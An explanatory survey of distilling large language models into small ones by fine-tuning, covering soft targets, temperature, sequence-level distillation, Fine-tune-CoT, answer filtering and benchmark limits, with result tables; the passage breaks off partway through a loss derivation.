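# Distilling large language models into small ones by fine-tuning: methods, costs and limits

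## Teacher and student models: what is transferred and how

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce what a large one, the teacher, does. When both are language models, the student usually learns from text the teacher generated, such as answers, explanations and worked solutions. The student has far fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and, if the distillation goes well, keeps much of the teacher's skill at some task.

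Developers distill large models because small ones are cheaper to run. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 350 gigabytes, more than any single graphics processor of its day could hold. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes and runs on one card, but without further training it is much weaker. A user can prompt either model by describing a task or showing a few examples in the input, which leaves the parameters unchanged. In 2022, prompting worked well with the largest models and poorly with small ones. With distillation, a developer pays for the large model once, at training time, and the small model handles the queries afterwards.

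### From model compression to soft targets

The idea predates large language models. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published a method called model compression. Their teachers were ensembles, groups of models whose combined predictions are more accurate than a single model's but take more computation to produce. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, by Ba and Caruana, describes the procedure as passing unlabelled data through the ensemble, recording its scores, and training one small neural network to reproduce them. The small networks had a thousandth as many parameters as the ensembles and were often just as accurate. A small network trained on the original labels often cannot match that accuracy. Ba and Caruana inferred that such a network could represent the accurate function, but that the training algorithms of the time could not find it from the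 labels alone.

A teacher model's output gives a probability to every class, so it carries more information than a label, which names only one. Even the tiny probabilities are informative. In their slides *Dark knowledge*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean use the example of a picture labelled "dog". The teacher, an ensemble of models, gives dog a probability of 0.9, cat 0.1, cow one in a million and car one in a billion. The probabilities for cow and car are both negligible, but cow is a thousand times likelier than car, which reflects what the ensemble has learned about how animals and cars look. The researchers call the full set of probabilities soft targets and the single label a hard target.

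Teacher probabilities as small as one in a million barely affect the student's training. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) addresses this by raising the softmax temperature, which makes those small probabilities larger.

### Temperature and the distillation loss

A network of this kind first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible output. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

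pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher T gives a flatter distribution. Suppose a teacher must choose the next word after "She poured the tea into the" and has three candidates:

| Candidate | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| mug | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| river | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

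At T = 1, "cup" is about 7.4 times as probable as "mug", but at T = 2 it is only 2.7 times as probable. The order of the candidates stays the same, but "mug" and "river" together now hold a third of the probability, up from about an eighth. The student can learn from these probabilities that "mug" is a closer alternative to "cup" than "river" is.

To train the student, one needs a measure of how far its probabilities q lie from the teacher's probabilities p. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Hinton and colleagues use the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which differs from it only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so both lead to the same student. Where the correct answer y is known, they add the ordinary cross-entropy with that answer. The full loss, the number that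 training drives down, is then

L = (1 − α) · CE(y, q at T = 1) + α · T² · KL(p at T ‖ q at T)

with α setting the balance between the two terms. The best results generally came with considerably less weight on the correct answers than on the soft targets. The factor T² is there because the gradients from the soft targets (the signals that adjust the parameters) shrink as 1/T², and without it every change of temperature would also change the balance. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

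The cross-entropy term depends only on the probability the student gives the correct word, while the KL term also compares the student's probabilities for the other words with the teacher's. A student might give "cup" 0.87, as the teacher does, but swap the other two probabilities, with 0.12 on "river" and 0.02 on "mug". If the correct word is "cup", the student's cross-entropy is 0.14, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher. The KL divergence is zero for the perfect copy and 0.20 for the swapped student at T = 1. At T = 2 it is 0.15 for the swapped student, or 0.62 after multiplying by T².

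At very high temperatures, distillation becomes equivalent to matching the teacher's logits directly, as Caruana's group had done. When T is large, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, and if the logits average zero in each example, the gradient for each option reduces to the student's logit minus the teacher's, divided by NT², where N is the number of options. Lower temperatures give less weight to very negative logits, which may be mostly noise. On a digit-recognition task, students with only 30 units in each of two layers did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, while students with 300 or more did about equally well at any temperature above 8. A student much too small to copy everything seems to benefit from ignoring some of the very negative logits.

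Training on soft targets produced large gains. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a big network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the big one's soft targets at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training set. After they adjusted a single number, the student's bias against the missing digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. In speech recognition, a model trained on 3% of the data with hard targets classified at most 44.5% of sound frames correctly. With soft targets it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on all the data, although the teacher that supplied those targets had been trained on the full set.

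### Whole outputs as targets

A classifier makes one choice per input, while a language model chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, studied how to distill such models, using machine translation. Word-level distillation, the direct extension of the classifier method, applies the loss above at every position in a reference translation. They tried temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2 and found that 1 worked best.

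Kim and Rush's second method treats the whole translation as a single choice. In principle, the student's probabilities q should match the teacher's probabilities p over every possible output t for an input x, which means minimising −Σₜ p(t | x) log q(t | x). That sum can't be computed in practice because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, so Kim and Rush replaced it with one term. They had the teacher translate each training sentence by beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step, and trained the student to minimise −log q(t̂ | x), where t̂ is the teacher's best output. This is the ordinary training loss of a language model, with the teacher's text in place of the human's.

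Sequence-level distillation trains the student on a single output from the teacher, which in Kim and Rush's English–German experiments held on average about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. It still outperformed word-level distillation. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, students that picked the most likely word at each step scored 14.7 without distillation, 15.4 with the word-level method and 18.9 with the sequence-level one. The teacher scored 19.5 with beam search but ran about ten times slower. Kim and Rush's explanation is that the student no longer uses parameters to model the whole space of possible translations and can concentrate on those near the teacher's output. Consistent with this, the sequence-level student's own top output held 16.9% of its probability, compared with 0.9% for the undistilled student.

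Kim and Rush also pointed out that one could sample from the teacher instead of taking its best output. The intractable sum is the average of −log q(t | x) over outputs drawn from the teacher, so a single sampled output gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of it. Fine-tuning on text sampled from a teacher is therefore distillation with a one-sample estimate of this sum. In the tea example, a student that learns from text sees "cup" in most samples and "mug" in about one of eight. It would need many samples of the same sentence to estimate the three probabilities that one soft target gives directly. The method is off-policy because the student learns only from sentences that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

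### Teachers behind an API

Researchers call distillation white-box when they can see the teacher's probabilities or internals, and black-box when they have only its text. The distinction started to matter when the strongest models became commercial services that outsiders reach through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests and receive replies. Customers can collect as much text as their budget allows, but they cannot run the model themselves or inspect its internals.

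Some services returned token probabilities as well as text. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, used OpenAI's code-davinci-002 as a teacher, and its API gave them the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. These usually added up to nearly 1, so they trained on them and set the rest to zero. The teacher and student split text into tokens differently, so a teacher token may have no counterpart in the student's vocabulary. Fu and colleagues therefore aligned the two token sequences with an algorithm of the kind biologists use to compare DNA, and used a hard target where tokens did not match one to one.

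Full distributions also take up a lot of space, since each token of training data needs a number for every entry in the vocabulary. Text avoids these problems because it takes little space, any student can train on it, and every API returns it. It became the norm for these practical reasons, although the evidence still indicates that soft targets hold more information.

### Worked solutions and the 100-billion-parameter threshold

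Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned language from a large amount of text. Each example pairs an input with a target output, and training adjusts the parameters to make the target more probable. An experiment on arithmetic showed that the content of the target matters a great deal.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 training and 1,000 test problems in grade-school math. People wrote the problems and explained the solutions in ordinary sentences. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people; the solution finds 8 dozen, then 96 cookies, then 6 each. The OpenAI team fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on these solutions, and it solved 20.6% of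 the test problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%.

Written-out solutions are expensive to collect by the thousand. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a large model will write them if it sees a few first. A standard prompt shows some example questions with bare answers. A chain-of-thought prompt adds the reasoning: Roger had 5 tennis balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6 more, 5 + 6 = 11. Given eight such examples, the model tends to work through a new question in the same way before it answers. The reasoning it writes is called a chain of thought, or a rationale. The percentages of GSM8K problems solved, by model size, were these (the GPT sizes are the researchers' presumption):

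| Model | Parameters | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Chain-of-thought prompting made the small models perform worse. They wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, made arithmetic mistakes, and often never gave an answer that a program could extract. Wei and colleagues concluded that the technique helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and for a while this was the common belief. The threshold was only approximate even in their own results, since the technique tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

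Wei and colleagues' finding was about prompting, and it left open what a small model could learn from training. They named the cost of serving large models as a limitation and suggested that synthetic data might replace human-written rationales in fine-tuning. The obvious next step was to have the large model write the solutions and fine-tune the small one on them, a method that *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) calls Fine-tune-CoT. Small models improved quickly after that. In *TinyGSM* (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on problems and Python solutions that GPT-3.5 had written.

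### Tests near to and far from the training data

A GSM8K score alone is weak evidence of what a student has learned, because the student may have trained on similar problems. In that case the test is in-distribution, meaning that its questions are new but of the same kind as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses questions of a different kind from the training data, and the difference can be small or large. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K and treated three other arithmetic sets, MultiArith, ASDiv and SVAMP, as out-of-distribution. All are primary-school word problems, and the main difference Fu and colleagues describe is in the things being counted, such as dogs and cats instead of apples and bananas. Because this shift is mild, a student that does well on these sets has not shown that it can do anything except arithmetic.

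For a harder shift, researchers have often used BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which includes tasks on logical deduction, dates, causal judgement and sorting words. It is drawn from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), BBH has 23 tasks, chosen by removing those on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater and those that were too small or awkward to score. Fu and colleagues give 26 tasks, and *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) gives 27 sub-tasks with 6,511 questions in all. The counts probably differ in part because some treat versions of a task as separate tasks.

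BBH has faults that affect any score a student gets. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) note in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another 5 have at most five, so random guessing does well. Some questions also have shortcuts. For example, in a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always mean a triangle. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90%, and reports on new models had largely stopped including BBH. It remains useful for the small students of 2022 and 2023, whose scores could drop a lot.

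## Fine-tune-CoT: training small models on a large model's worked solutions

In December 2022, Namgyu Ho, Laura Schmid and Se-Young Yun of KAIST, a Korean university, tested whether small models can learn to reason from a large model's solutions. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, they used a teacher with 175 billion parameters and students 26 to almost 600 times smaller. All the students were far below the size at which Wei and colleagues had seen chain-of-thought prompting improve results. Their method, Fine-tune-CoT, needs the teacher's text output, a set of questions with known answers, and one ordinary fine-tuning run per task.

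### From question to training sample

The teacher was text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Ho and colleagues sent it each training question followed by "Let's think step by step", which is enough to make a model of that size write out its reasoning. They then added "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. Eight worked examples in the prompt would have made the teacher more accurate (accuracy on MultiArith rises from 78.7% to 93.0%), but each request would have cost about eight times as much.

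The researchers then compared the teacher's final answer with the known answer and threw the solution away if the two differed. This is answer-based filtering. It looks only at the last number or letter, so a solution with a faulty step in the middle can get through. Each surviving solution became a pair of input and target. One sample, slightly shortened, looks like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
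| Input: question | A pet store has 56 puppies. It sells 24 in one day and puts the rest in cages, 4 to a cage. How many cages does it use? |
| Target: rationale | The store started with 56 puppies and sold 24, so 32 are left. With 4 puppies in each cage, the store has 8 cages. |
| Target: answer | 8 |

Short markers separate the question, rationale and answer, and another at the end teaches the student when to stop. The student then goes through ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these pairs. Because the rationale comes before the answer in the target, the student learns to write its own solution before answering. At test time it gets only the question. For comparison, Ho and colleagues also fine-tuned students on targets containing only the answer.

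### Results on twelve tasks

The tests covered 12 datasets, six of them made up of arithmetic word problems. Two others come from BIG-Bench. In Date Understanding the student works out a date from a short description, and in Tracking Shuffled Objects it works out who holds which ball after a series of swaps. In Last Letter Concatenation it joins the last letters of several words, and in Coin Flip it determines whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others have not. CommonSenseQA and StrategyQA require everyday and factual knowledge.

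The main students were GPT-3 models with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. For datasets with no official split, Ho and colleagues put a random 70% of the questions into training and tested on the rest, which made some of the test sets tiny: 180 questions for MultiArith and 111 for Date Understanding. These are the percentages of correct answers for the largest student:

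| Task | Guessing | Teacher | Student, prompted to think step by step | Fine-tuned on answers | Fine-tuned on rationales | Several rationales per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 0 | 82.2 | 1.3 | 24.3 | 20.4 | 24.3 |
| AddSub | 0 | 79.0 | 2.5 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 31.1 |
| MultiArith | 0 | 78.9 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| SVAMP | 0 | 64.7 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 40.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 | – |
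| AQUA | 20 | 34.3 | 21.3 | 15.4 | 24.0 | – |
| Date Understanding | 17 | 73.9 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 33 | 50.2 | 31.1 | 33.8 | 64.4 | 73.3 |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 0 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| Coin Flip | 50 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 72.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | 20 | 61.8 | 20.0 | 76.2 | 56.8 | – |
| StrategyQA | 50 | 53.6 | 51.1 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 |

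With prompting alone, the student solved very few problems. On MultiArith, it solved 5% when prompted, 15% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 33% after fine-tuning on rationales. Training on rationales gave higher accuracy than training on answers alone on seven of the 12 tasks and lower accuracy on the other five.

The gains were largest on tasks that follow a regular step-by-step pattern and need little calculation, such as working out dates or tracking swapped balls. Some of these gains may be exaggerated, because the answers-only baseline was erratic. On Date Understanding, the 1.3-billion-parameter student reached 31.5% when trained on answers alone, while a student five times its size reached only 14.4%, which is worse than guessing. A bad training run therefore probably explains part of the 46-point gap in the table.

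Ho and colleagues read samples of the output on the arithmetic datasets and found that many of the errors were miscalculations. In one problem about planting trees, the student correctly set up 33 + 44 but got 83. A student that writes out its steps has more chances to make a mistake than one that gives only a number, which may explain why fine-tuning on answers alone worked better on SingleEq and AddSub, where the problems are short.

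GSM8K was too hard for every student, and the 6.7-billion-parameter one scored only 6.75%. Most of its correct answers were luck. In one problem, Zaid earns $6,000 a month and spends a quarter of it on rent and a third on fuel. The student put the rent at $300 and the fuel at $150, made several more errors, and still reached the right answer, $350. The teacher solved only 40% of the GSM8K problems, so if it did about as well on the 7,473 training questions, the filter would have left roughly 3,000 solutions. A limit of 128 tokens per rationale also cut off about three in ten of the teacher's solutions. Raising the limit to 512 raised the student's score only to 7.96%, so truncation can't have been the main problem.

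The student did better than its teacher on Tracking Shuffled Objects and Coin Flip. This is because the teacher answered each question without seeing any examples, while the student had trained on hundreds of solutions to the same kind of question, with the teacher's failed attempts filtered out.

### Several rationales per question

The last column of the table comes from an extension that Ho and colleagues call diverse reasoning. They sampled D solutions to each question from the teacher, instead of taking only its most likely one, and kept every solution that ended in the right answer. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 so that the wording and order of steps varied. D was 64 for MultiArith and SVAMP and 8 for the other tasks. They skipped the largest datasets because of the cost.

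Training the 6.7-billion-parameter student on 64 sampled rationales per question instead of one, which is called diverse reasoning, raised its accuracy by about 26 points on MultiArith and 17 on SVAMP. Most of the improvement came from understanding the questions better, and calculation errors fell little. In one SVAMP problem, Danny finds 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps at the park and now has 31 caps and 9 wrappers in his collection. The question is how many more wrappers than caps he found at the park. A student trained on one rationale per question subtracted 5 from 9 instead of from 65. Mistakes like this, caused by numbers the solution doesn't need, were less common with diverse reasoning.

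The training loss for diverse reasoning is

L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[âᵢⱼ = aᵢ] · log q(rᵢⱼ, aᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is question i, aᵢ its known answer, rᵢⱼ the j-th sampled rationale for it, âᵢⱼ the answer that rationale reached, and q the probability the student gives the rationale and answer. The bracket is 1 if âᵢⱼ is right and 0 otherwise. Sixty-four samples reflect the teacher's distribution much better than one does, but the filter changes what the student is estimating. It learns the teacher's distribution over solutions that happened to come out right.

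Repeated sampling also keeps more hard questions in the training set. If the teacher had a 40% chance of solving each question, one attempt would leave 60% of the questions without a correct solution, and eight attempts would leave fewer than 2%. Real questions vary in difficulty, and the teacher would never solve some of them. Easy questions also end up with many more copies in the training set than hard ones, so the student practises more on what the teacher finds easy.

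Sampling many rationales was the central idea of another method from the same period. Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, prompted code-davinci-002 with about ten rationales, some of which they had written by hand, and drew 30 solutions for each training question at a temperature of 1. The filter then discarded between 34% and 45% of them, depending on the dataset. Their student was OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and their tasks were multiple-choice: CommonSenseQA, QuaRel (for example, whether carpet or ice is rougher) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). The accuracies, in per cent, were:

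| Training target | CommonSenseQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.0 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| One rationale per question | 68.2 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| 30 rationales per question | 67.0 | 83.8 | 67.0 |

On OpenBookQA, training on one rationale per question worked worse than training on the answer alone, but training on 30 worked better. Increasing the number to 50 made almost no further difference.

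Li and colleagues tested whether the variety of the rationales or their number mattered by cutting the set to about five per question. They chose rationales with different content, those to which the teacher model assigned the highest probability, or a random sample. Variety helped a little, but random selection was hard to beat, and no set of five came near the full 30. Most of the benefit seems to come from having more text.

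Later experiments with much stronger models support this. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a training set for reasoning, most with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. With the set fixed at 31,600 samples, training on 16 answers per question worked about as well as training on one answer each to 16 times as many questions. They chose 16 because it let them enlarge the set without finding new questions.

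### GSM8K with a larger student

Small students can score higher than 6.75% on GSM8K. At almost the same time as Ho and colleagues, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, fine-tuned T5 XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. It solved 8.11% of the test problems when trained on answers alone, 21.99% when trained on rationales from PaLM 540B, and 18.42% when trained on rationales from GPT-3. Training on GSM8K's human-written solutions gave 19.94%, so the teachers' rationales were about as useful as the human solutions.

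Magister and colleagues also measured how much arithmetic errors lowered the student's score. They ran its output through a calculator that recomputes each equation and carries the corrected result forward. If the student writes 5 + 5 = 11 and then 11 × 2 = 22, the calculator changes the results to 10 and 20. This raised the score from 21.99% to 38.21%. The student had set up many problems correctly but made arithmetic errors, as Ho and colleagues had seen in their own samples.

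The student also solved more problems when it was trained on more rationales: 6.29% with 213, 11.22% with 1,067, and 21.99% with all 5,337. Accuracy was still rising at the largest size, and the researchers thought that a larger set might improve it further.

Several things could explain why T5 did much better than the GPT-3 student. T5 was larger and had a different architecture, and its teacher wrote better solutions because it had eight worked examples in its prompt. The number of samples can't be the whole explanation, since T5 scored higher with 1,067 rationales than the GPT-3 student did with roughly 3,000. The fine-tuning may also have differed. Ho and colleagues suspected from the price of OpenAI's fine-tuning service that it adjusted only a small set of parameters.

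Magister and colleagues also put the correct answer into the prompt, between the question and the rationale, to guide the teacher toward it. This raised the share of PaLM's solutions with the right final answer from 59.98% to 79.37%, which left many more samples after filtering. They compared solutions written with and without the answer and found that most of the benefit came from fixing a missing or incorrect step. They did not train a student on solutions written without the answer, so their experiments don't show whether the change helped the student.

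### Commonsense questions

On CommonSenseQA, the GPT-3 student trained on answers alone scored 76%, and the one trained on rationales scored 57%. Ho and colleagues think the benchmark is partly to blame, because the correct option is often subjective. One question asks why Billy might set aside time for fun after work. The student trained on rationales wrote that he might be tired and that having fun could help him relax and feel happier. It chose "happiness", but the official answer is "stress relief".

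The teacher probably hurt the student trained on rationales more than the benchmark did. It answered only 62% of the questions correctly, so the student trained on labels, which used all 9,741 training questions, scored well above the teacher. The student trained on rationales saw only the questions the teacher had answered correctly, about 6,000 if the teacher's accuracy was the same on the training set, and it learned to imitate a reasoner that was less accurate than the labels.

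Li and colleagues' results support this reading. Their teacher scored 78% on CommonSenseQA with chain-of-thought prompting, and their student scored 67% to 68% when trained on rationales and 63% when trained on answers alone. Ho and colleagues' student of the same size scored 43% with rationales but 71% with answers alone, higher than Li and colleagues' student scored with either method. Better rationales therefore closed the gap with answer-only training, but these results don't show that rationales are the best way to train for this task. Li and colleagues' teacher also did better without chain-of-thought prompting, at 82%.

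StrategyQA asks questions that need specific facts, such as whether frost is common during some college commencements. On this dataset, Magister and colleagues' T5 scored 68.12% when trained on answers only, 67.15% with PaLM's rationales and 63.77% with GPT-3's. Their text describes a gain to 71.98% from rationales, but their table lists that figure under the dataset's human-written rationales. They attribute the weak result to the student's lack of factual knowledge. A rationale can show a model how to combine two facts, but that doesn't help if the model never learned them.

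### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A teacher that guesses among five or six options will sometimes pick the correct one, and the answer filter will keep its solution even if the reasoning is wrong. To see how often this happened, Ho and colleagues read the 170 teacher solutions that reached the correct answer on the Date Understanding training questions, and found wrong or misleading steps in 47 (28%). They trained students on the other 123. To control for the smaller training set, they also trained students on 123 solutions drawn at random from the 170.

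| Training set | 0.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 solutions with the right answer | 17.1 | 38.7 | 60.4 |
| 123 with reasoning checked by hand | 17.1 | 28.8 | 55.0 |
| 123 drawn at random from the 170 | 17.1 | 18.9 | 50.5 |

Checked solutions gave better results than the same number of unchecked ones, but the larger unchecked set did better still. Ho and colleagues conclude that more solutions can make up for lower quality, and that even a flawed rationale can teach the student something. The smallest student stayed at the level of guessing with every set. The evidence from the largest student is weak. Its scores of 60.4%, 55.0% and 50.5% on 111 test questions are 67, 61 and 56 correct answers, and differences of five or six questions could easily be chance. The middle student's gaps are about twice as wide and in the same direction, which makes the conclusion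 more believable.

Some later experiments found no benefit from filtering out solutions with wrong answers. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 solutions, filtered them in various ways and trained on 31,600 of what remained. In mathematics, students averaged 64.8% when the solutions were chosen at random and 61.4% when GPT had verified the answers, while training on all 63,200 gave 65.6%. They dropped filtering altogether. In the experiments of *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), students fine-tuned on unfiltered solutions also did better than those fine-tuned only on solutions with correct answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, students trained on filtered solutions scored 2 to 11 points higher than those trained on everything the teacher wrote. Filtering probably helps more when the teacher is often wrong, and Li and colleagues' teacher was wrong more than a third of the time.

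*Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) uses a second language model to reject solutions that pass the answer check but contain invented or irrelevant steps, automating what Ho and colleagues did by hand. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) instead keeps the faulty rationales and trains the student to correct them.

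A solution can also have a right answer and sound steps and still be a bad training example. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested the kind of prompt that Magister and colleagues used in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). They had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, solve 935 mathematics problems twice, once given only the problem and once also given the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only correct solutions from both runs and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, about the same as before fine-tuning. The copy trained on solutions written with the answer scored 78.9%. It also scored 5 points lower than the first copy on GSM8K and 27 points lower on olympiad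 problems.

Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to solutions that work backwards from the answer. When the large model was shown the answer, it stated that answer within the first fifth of its reasoning 47% of the time, compared with 27% when it was not. The student learned to reason backwards too, although it had not been given the answer. Prompting the large model to derive the result before stating it removed much of the damage. It is uncertain how far this applies to T5, because a student that starts at 8% can fall much less than one that starts at 95%.

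### Questions from unseen templates

Ho and colleagues found that all of the 12 datasets except GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and StrategyQA contain questions built from shared templates. For example, one template gives tomorrow's date and asks for the date a year before today. A random split puts questions from the same template in both the training and test sets, so a student can do well by recognising the template and filling in the new numbers.

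They therefore sorted the questions of MultiArith and Date Understanding by template and split them again, so that no template appeared on both sides. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Student | MultiArith, random split | MultiArith, unseen templates | Date Understanding, random split | Date Understanding, unseen templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 5.6 | 5.3 | 17.1 | 22.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.9 | 7.5 | 38.7 | 35.2 |
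| 6.7 billion | 34.4 | 21.4 | 60.4 | 49.1 |

The largest student lost more than a third of its MultiArith score and about a fifth of its Date Understanding score. (Its 34.4% differs slightly from the 33.3% above because of a tighter limit on output length.) Some of the drop may come from harder templates in the new test sets, but much of it is probably because pattern matching had raised the student's scores on the random split.

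Ho and colleagues reply that the student still does far better than guessing or prompting, which got at most 10% on MultiArith and 15% on Date Understanding. They argue that the templates act as cues that help the student understand the question, and that it does not just memorise solutions. The scores on unseen templates partly support this, because a student that had only memorised could not have reached 49% where guessing gives 17%. But Ho and colleagues did not repeat the answers-only baseline on the new split, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of rationales over answers remains.

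Another of their results suggests that the random split was easy to exploit. A T5 model with only 60 million parameters, fine-tuned on answers alone, scored 80% on Date Understanding and 94% on Tracking Shuffled Objects. It beat both the 175-billion-parameter teacher and the 6.7-billion-parameter student trained with one rationale per question. Ho and colleagues credit T5's architecture, which lets the model look at the whole question at once, but for a model that small, regularities in the templates are at least as likely an explanation. The reported scores are also the best test results from 20 passes over the training data, which inflates them.

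Training on rationales may make a student rely less on surface cues in some tasks. Li and colleagues trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then tested them on a contrast set of reviews that people had edited slightly, usually so that the correct label changed. The model trained only on labels scored 96.1% on the original test set and 81.6% on the contrast set, while the model trained on rationales scored 95.5% and 92.0%.

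Fine-tuned models did less well on problems longer than those they were trained on. Magister and colleagues trained T5 on last-letter and coin-flip problems with two words or two flips, then tested it on three and four. The model trained on rationales solved 86.7% of three-flip problems, against 13.1% for the model trained only on answers, but it did slightly worse on four flips, at 70.5% against 73.8%. On last-letter problems, the model trained on rationales scored zero at both lengths. PaLM 540B, given only a few worked examples in its prompt, solved 94.8% of the three-word problems.

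## Distilling Step-by-Step: learning the explanation as a second task

A student trained with Fine-tune-CoT writes out its reasoning before every answer, which makes each answer slower and more expensive to produce. On five of Ho and colleagues' 12 tasks, the student was also less accurate than one trained on answers alone. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), a team from the University of Washington and Google, used the explanations only during training. They trained the student on two tasks, giving the label (the correct answer) and writing the explanation. Once in use, the student gives only the label.

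### Two tasks for one student

The teacher was PaLM 540B. For each dataset, Hsieh and colleagues prompted it with about ten worked examples, and it wrote a rationale and a label for every training question. Each question then became two training samples, with a prefix to tell the student which task to do. This example, slightly reworded, comes from Hsieh and Lee's *Distilling step-by-step* (2023):

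| Prefix | Question | Target |
|---|---|---|
| label | Sammy wants to be where the people are. Where might he go? (five options) | populated areas |
| rationale | the same question and options | It has to be a place with many people, and only populated areas fit that. |

The student trains on both kinds of sample, and the loss adds them up:

L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

L_label = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

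L_rationale = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), rᵢ)

Here f is the student, xᵢ is question i of N, yᵢ is its label, rᵢ is PaLM's rationale, and ℓ is the cross-entropy between the student's predicted tokens and the target. λ sets the weight of the explanation loss. Hsieh and colleagues list no value for it among their training settings. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the same code and data and gives each loss a weight of 0.5, equivalent to λ = 1 up to an overall factor.

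The labels yᵢ come from people where a labelled dataset exists and from PaLM where it does not. Human labels and the rationales have different sources, and the method has no filter like Ho and colleagues', so a rationale can support a different answer from the label.

At test time, the user puts the label prefix before the question and the student replies with only the label, so the explanations add a little computation during training and none afterwards.

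### Two other places to put the rationale

A rationale can also go into the student's input, so that the student predicts the label from the question and the explanation together. Hsieh and colleagues built such a system for comparison, with a 220-million-parameter student and rationales from PaLM. But PaLM has to write a rationale for every new question, so the large model must still run whenever the student is used, which defeats the main purpose of distillation.

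Fine-tune-CoT and most later work instead join rationale and label into one string and train the student to produce the whole of it. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) still describes this as the dominant recipe. The loss for one question is −log q(r, y | x), where q is the student's probability, and it splits into two terms:

−log q(r, y | x) = −log q(r | x) − log q(y | x, r)

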